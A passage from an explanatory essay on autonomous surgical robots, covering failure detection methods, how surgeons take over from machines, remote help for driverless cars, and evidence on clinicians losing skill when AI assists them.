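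Surgical outcomes also take longer to appear. A car company usually knows about a crash within minutes, but an injured duct may narrow over months. If a manufacturer updated its robot every month and followed patients for 90 days, it would have released three new versions by the time it had the results for the first.

Experience also carries over less easily from one patient to the next than from one car to another on the same road. Thousands of Waymo cars can cross the same junction, so what is learned there helps the next car. A surgical robot has never operated on its next patient, who may have an unusual duct. Even in driving, Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to the cities Waymo enters next.

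A fair comparison with human surgeons would have to match patients by the difficulty of their operations, much as Waymo matches streets, but that difficulty often becomes clear only during surgery. A registry that recorded the difficulty of every operation, including those that the robot declined or that a surgeon took over and finished, would avoid the gaps in the FDA's reports.

Counting injuries would still not be enough. In Austin, cameras on the buses revealed the problem before any car hit a child. If a robot routinely clipped ducts before the anatomy was clear but happened to clip the right ones, its injury record might look excellent for years. Independent reviewers could find the habit much sooner by watching videos of operations that went well.

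## Recognising a case beyond the machine and handing it to a person

A robot that can't treat every patient could still do much of a surgeon's work if it recognised the patients it couldn't treat and left them to a person. Krieger and Dupont's step-by-step answer depends on this arrangement, which requires the robot to detect trouble early enough, a surgeon to be able to take over in time, and surgeons to stay good at difficult operations after robots have taken most of the easy ones.

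### How a robot can notice trouble

A policy learns from a collection of recordings, and its training *distribution* is the range of situations in them and how often each occurs. *Out-of-distribution detection* measures how much a new situation differs from those recordings. For example, software can convert each training image into a list of numbers describing its contents, do the same with the live image, and raise an alarm if the live image is unlike all the others. This should catch a camera covered in blood. But it may also react to something harmless, such as a new colour of surgical drape, and it will miss a patient whose case is dangerous but whose anatomy looks ordinary.

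An *uncertainty estimate* measures how much confidence to place in a policy's choice of next movement. One common method is to train an *ensemble*, a group of copies of the policy that start from different random values, and compare the movements they output. These movements are usually similar in situations that the training data cover well, and tend to differ in situations that the data cover poorly.

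*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble of five copies of a model on a research version of the da Vinci robot. The robot had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a chosen shape, although the copies had trained only on a simulated box. It succeeded in all 20 straightforward trials, but in only one of 15 others that involved a poor grip, an unfamiliar shape or a fold that required two movements.

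The amount of disagreement between the copies barely distinguished successes from failures. The change in disagreement at the start of the task worked much better, because disagreement usually fell further when the robot was going to succeed. The team used 30 trials to choose thresholds for this change, then ran 40 new trials in which a person finished the task by remote control whenever the change crossed a threshold. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40.

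| When the robot calls a person | Trials it keeps, of 40 | Its failures | Success on accepted cases | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 21 | 48% | 0 |
| The copies disagree about position | 17 | 2 | 88% | 4 |
| The copies disagree about position or rotation | 11 | 1 | 91% | 9 |

The strictest rule prevented one more failure than the middle one, but the robot also gave up five trials in which it would have succeeded. A designer can trade coverage against success by changing the threshold, but only a better detector can improve both. Thompson and colleagues say that the middle rule allowed autonomous work in 78.9% of trials, but that figure is 15 of the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help. Coverage across all 40 trials was 42.5%.

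Thresholds may also need adjusting for each new task. On a two-arm task, the position rule triggered a call for human help in 7 of 10 trials, though only one trial needed it.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) proposes a similar ensemble that returns control to the surgeon in unfamiliar situations. It also suggests training the robot on the surgeon's corrections. Over time, this would give the robot more data on the cases that were hardest for it, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.

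### Setting a threshold without recorded failures

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold that limits false alarms. Suppose a detector scores how strange each moment of a run looks, and engineers record the highest score from each of 19 successful runs. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is 1 in 20. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores should therefore limit false alarms to at most 5% of successful runs. With N runs the limit is 1/(N + 1), so a 1% limit requires 99 successful runs.

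The engineers don't need any examples of failure, which is a great advantage in surgery. But they have to assume that later runs resemble the first 19, which may not be true with a new hospital, camera or type of patient. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training detectors on deliberately altered scenes makes them more robust to such changes.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every run a random score would satisfy it but catch only about 5% of failures. Engineers still have to measure how many failures a detector catches, and the result depends on which failures they test it on.

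### What current detectors catch

The best surgical results so far come from Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They trained a detector on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show a moment later, given the robot's recent commands. It raises an alarm when the real image doesn't match the prediction. They set the alarm threshold from 19 successful runs, as in the example above. They then tested the detector on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks with a real robot, pulling synthetic tissue aside and inserting a small tube.

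With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and gave false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, it caught only 46.2%. The endoscope in keyhole surgery usually sits further from the instrument tips than a wrist camera does, so a hospital would need to test the detector with its own camera arrangement.

The team caused 230 of the failures on purpose, for example by opening the gripper or adding drops of blood to the image. The detector caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 failures that arose naturally. The second figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, though all the tissue was synthetic.

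On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the image to 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position. A one-second delay may leave time to recover a dropped needle, but a clip applier can close in that time. False alarms also become more likely as a procedure gets longer. If each of the 17 tasks in the clip-and-cut sequence had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of operations would be interrupted needlessly at least once.

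*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a short delay alone doesn't show that a detector is good, because one that instantly raised an alarm on every run would have the shortest delay. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors, one that reliably catches erratic movement and one that can react before the movement becomes erratic, and raises an alarm if either responds. Together they catch more failures than either does alone, but the person on call receives false alarms from both.

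A robot can also use its uncertainty to correct itself. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that plans each series of movements twice, from slightly different random starting values. The robot stops at the first step where the two plans diverge, looks again and makes a new plan. Success rose from 55% to 60% in handling a needle and from 55% to 80% in handling artificial tissue. With 20 trials per task setting, the needle result could easily be chance. Replanning reduces the need for a fallback, but the system never gives up and calls a surgeon.

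### Why a confident error escapes

Huang and colleagues also tested an ensemble, made up of copies of the model, on their failures. It caught 32% of them, but none of the 20 runs in which a needle slipped or the 20 needle runs with blood on the image. The copies had learned from the same demonstrations, so they could all predict the same wrong movement. Agreement between them shows that the training data support one answer, but that answer may be wrong for the patient.

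Suppose the main bile duct looks just like a cystic duct. The image resembles thousands in the training data, so out-of-distribution detection does not flag it. The copies in an ensemble all propose placing a clip. The robot clips the wrong duct, but the clip closes as expected, so a detector like Huang's, which checks whether the scene responds normally to the robot's commands, would not raise an alarm either. Huang and colleagues designed their system to detect failures of execution, and they suggest adding separate checks on the procedure.

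The most useful check would rely on information that the policy doesn't have. An X-ray of the ducts, which Nassar took routinely, can reveal a mistake that the camera can't show. Surgeons are prone to the same confident error, so such a check would help them too. Many policies lack even simpler checks. GR00T-H, for example, has no way to detect unexpected events.

### What a person needs to take over

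Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the classic argument about handing control to people in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch a machine that seldom fails and take over when something is badly wrong.

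People are poorly suited to monitoring a machine and taking over when it can't cope. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Manual skill fades without use. An operator who hasn't been controlling the process also doesn't know its current state. Bainbridge noted that plant operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Yet a takeover usually happens when conditions are unusual, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

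Bainbridge added that a machine can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A surgical robot might keep pulling harder on tissue that is starting to tear, so that the surgeon learns of the problem only when the tissue gives way. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Similarly, a robot could report how much it is compensating, even while it is succeeding.

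*Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, describes a related risk in reading heart scans, which it calls "operator's dropout". People may rely too much on software that doesn't require them to stay actively involved, and miss its errors.

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to respond to a request to take control. But when Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over in non-urgent situations, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

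A person who takes over from a machine quickly doesn't necessarily perform well. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse, for example by checking their mirrors less. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A specification that gives a surgeon ten seconds to take over should therefore state what the surgeon must have achieved by then, since getting both hands on the controls is much easier than identifying the bile duct.

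An alarm would be more useful if it identified the problem. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested software that classifies a real robot's failures by type. It was right 54% to 57% of the time on tasks it had trained on, but only 13% to 22% on new tasks, where guessing would have scored 20%. A surgeon called to an unfamiliar problem would probably have to diagnose it without help from the alarm.

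### When waiting is safe

How quickly a person can take over matters much less if the machine can stop safely, as a blood-drawing robot can by withdrawing its needle. But if an artery is bleeding during robotic surgery, the surgeon has to be in the room, ready to operate and already familiar with what the robot has done.

Most operations contain both safe points to pause and dangerous steps. Designers could have the robot pause at the last safe point before each dangerous step until the surgeon has looked at the anatomy and confirmed that it may continue. The surgeon would then be alert if the next step went wrong. Merat's experiment offers some support for planned handovers, since drivers did better when the car returned control at predictable times than when it did so because they had looked away from the road.

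Pausing for approval takes up the surgeon's time, and a surgeon who approves hundreds of correct plans may start approving them without checking them. Pausing also can't prevent every emergency, because a clip may slip off long after the robot has placed it.

### One person and several machines

Much of the economic case for automation depends on one person supervising several machines, as a phlebotomist may do with up to three Alettas. Robotics researchers use a simple estimate of how many machines a person can manage:

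number of machines = (time a machine works alone / time it then needs from a person) + 1.

If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person could manage five robots. But this assumes that the person is always free and immediately understands the situation. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added drones' waiting time to a model of how many drones one operator can control. The predicted number fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening and were slow to notice that a drone needed them. If each robot in the example waited 5 minutes for attention, the estimate would fall from five to three.

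Waiting for a person to take over wastes time in a blood-drawing clinic, but it could be fatal in an operating theatre. Suppose one surgeon supervises three operations, each of which needs the surgeon 5% of the time. If these needs arise independently, then when an emergency starts in one operation, there is a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) that at least one of the other two already needs the surgeon. A second surgeon on call would greatly reduce that risk, but would also remove much of the saving from sharing one surgeon.

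### Remote help for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis have the most experience with robots that call people for help. When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, such as a lane blocked by cones, it can send a question and live video to a remote worker. The worker might answer that the road is closed or suggest a path around the obstacle. The car's software can reject the suggestion, and it continues to steer and brake throughout, so a delay in the connection shouldn't by itself cause a crash.

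The arrangement relies on cars being able to wait and on their needing help at different times. In 2023 Cruise said that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one worker for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, a fleet of 1,000 cars would keep 30 out of 50 workers busy on average. If some event raised the share to 10%, 100 cars would need help at once and half would have to wait.

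Waymo had this problem during the San Francisco power cut. The connection to a person can also fail. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the city's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said crowds at a music festival across town had overloaded the mobile network. Hospitals would have to plan for similar events, such as a network failure or a faulty software update that stops several robots at once.

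Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction on a red light after a worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider fell while trying to avoid it. The failure rate of a system that hands cases to people has to include those people's errors.

### Whether practitioners lose skill

Even a surgeon who arrives in time to take over may be out of practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three risks: *deskilling*, or losing a skill; *never-skilling*, or not developing a skill because a machine does the work that would have taught it; and *mis-skilling*, or learning a machine's mistakes. Deskilling would affect today's surgeons first. Never-skilling could be worse in the long run, because trainees usually learn to remove difficult gallbladders by first removing many easy ones.

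The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before it was introduced with examinations from the three months after, on days when it was off.

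When working without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before it was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and became less attentive without it.

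But the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients less likely to have adenomas. In Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a gastroenterologist at Stanford also objects that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

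Other results in the paper leave it unclear whether the doctors lost skill. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the software helps at all, this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the patients or the workload. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination stayed about the same. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and some decline would be likely there even if skill hadn't changed.

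A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. They counted patients with a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
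|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small drop among experienced doctors is compatible with no change and with odds 24% lower than before, but not with the 31% reduction in the Polish study. Among inexperienced doctors, the rise that remained after the software was removed largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period.

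Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when the researchers tested them again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once the software is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software didn't decline, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. Surgeons who shared their work with a robot would be like the Polish doctors, since they would keep using the machine and have to manage without it at short notice.

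*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one, and notes that seasonal changes could also explain that study's result. The evidence that medical AI erodes skill is thin. But a robot that did most gallbladder operations would take away far more practice than an AI that marks growths on a screen while the doctor holds the instrument and examines every patient.

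Airline pilots are a closer comparison. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their manual control was mostly intact, even when they had rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. If surgeons are similar, they might keep their manual skill but get worse at judging when the anatomy is wrong, and the fallback mainly requires that judgement.

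### When the gain disappears

The benefit of sharing work with a robot depends on both the robot and the people:

overall failure = coverage × machine failure + (1 − coverage) × human failure on declined cases.

In an invented example, 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. People fail on 1% of the easy cases and 11% of the hard ones, so working alone they fail on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2.0% overall. If a robot takes all the easy cases and fails on 0.5% of them, while people keep the hard ones, the overall failure rate falls to 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 11%, or 1.55%.

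The robot has halved failures in the easier 90% of cases, but overall failures have fallen by less than a quarter because most of them were in the hard cases. If people then get worse at the hard cases, the gain shrinks. It disappears if their failure rate on those cases rises by about 41%, to 15.5%, because 0.45% + 0.1 × 15.5% equals 2.0%, the original overall rate.

Nobody knows whether surgeons would get worse by that much. The Polish figures show how they could, if lost skill caused the fall in detection, because a modest fall in detection can mean a large rise in failures. Suppose 40% of the patients had an adenoma. The doctors would then have missed adenomas in 11.6 of every hundred patients before the software arrived and in 17.6 afterwards, an increase of 52%.

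The calculation also assumes that the robot recognises every hard case. Suppose it fails on 30% of the hard cases it wrongly accepts. The gain would then disappear if it accepted about 24% of all hard cases, even if people lost no skill. If it accepted 10%, patients would be worse off overall once people's failure rate on the remaining hard cases rose above about 13.9%.

Unnecessary handovers do much less harm. If the robot also declined a tenth of the easy cases, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.55% to about 1.6%. People would treat nearly twice as many cases, which costs money but gives them practice. A cautious threshold is therefore sensible in this example, as long as the hospital has enough staff.

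### Keeping people in practice

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, and since 2013 the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

A hospital could keep surgeons in practice by giving them some easy operations that the robot would otherwise do. In the invented example, giving people a fifth of the easy cases would raise overall failure from 1.55% to 1.64%. This would be worthwhile if the practice kept their failure rate on hard cases at least 0.9 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The added risk is small, but the patients who bear it are not the ones who benefit, so the hospital ought to tell them.

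Rotation means alternating between work with the machine and work without it. The Polish centres already did this, switching the software on and off by date, and detection on the "off" days still fell. If the software caused that fall, alternating days isn't enough by itself to prevent it. Longer periods without the machine might work better, as the Norwegian results weakly suggest, but no trial has compared different schedules.

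A hospital could also send the hard cases to fewer surgeons. If ten surgeons each do 60 operations a year and a robot takes over 90% of them, each surgeon is left with six. Swedish surgeons with so few acute operations were much more likely to convert to open surgery than busy ones. Two surgeons could split the 60 remaining cases and do 30 each, but two people can't be available every night of the year.

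Simulation has the best evidence, though mostly for learning a skill rather than keeping it. In a 2002 trial by Neal Seymour and colleagues, 16 trainee surgeons each removed a gallbladder from a patient. Those who had not trained in virtual reality were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn other tissue. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports that trainees who practised stitching a kidney wound while AI showed them an expert's movements still outperformed others when the guidance was off. Machine help can therefore build skill if the training includes regular tests without it.

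Surgical teams can also rehearse emergencies in simulators. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with a checklist and 23% without one. A hospital could similarly stage robot failures without warning at different points in an operation and measure how long the surgeon takes to regain control. Bainbridge cautioned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so instructors would need to keep adding real failures and near misses to the exercises.
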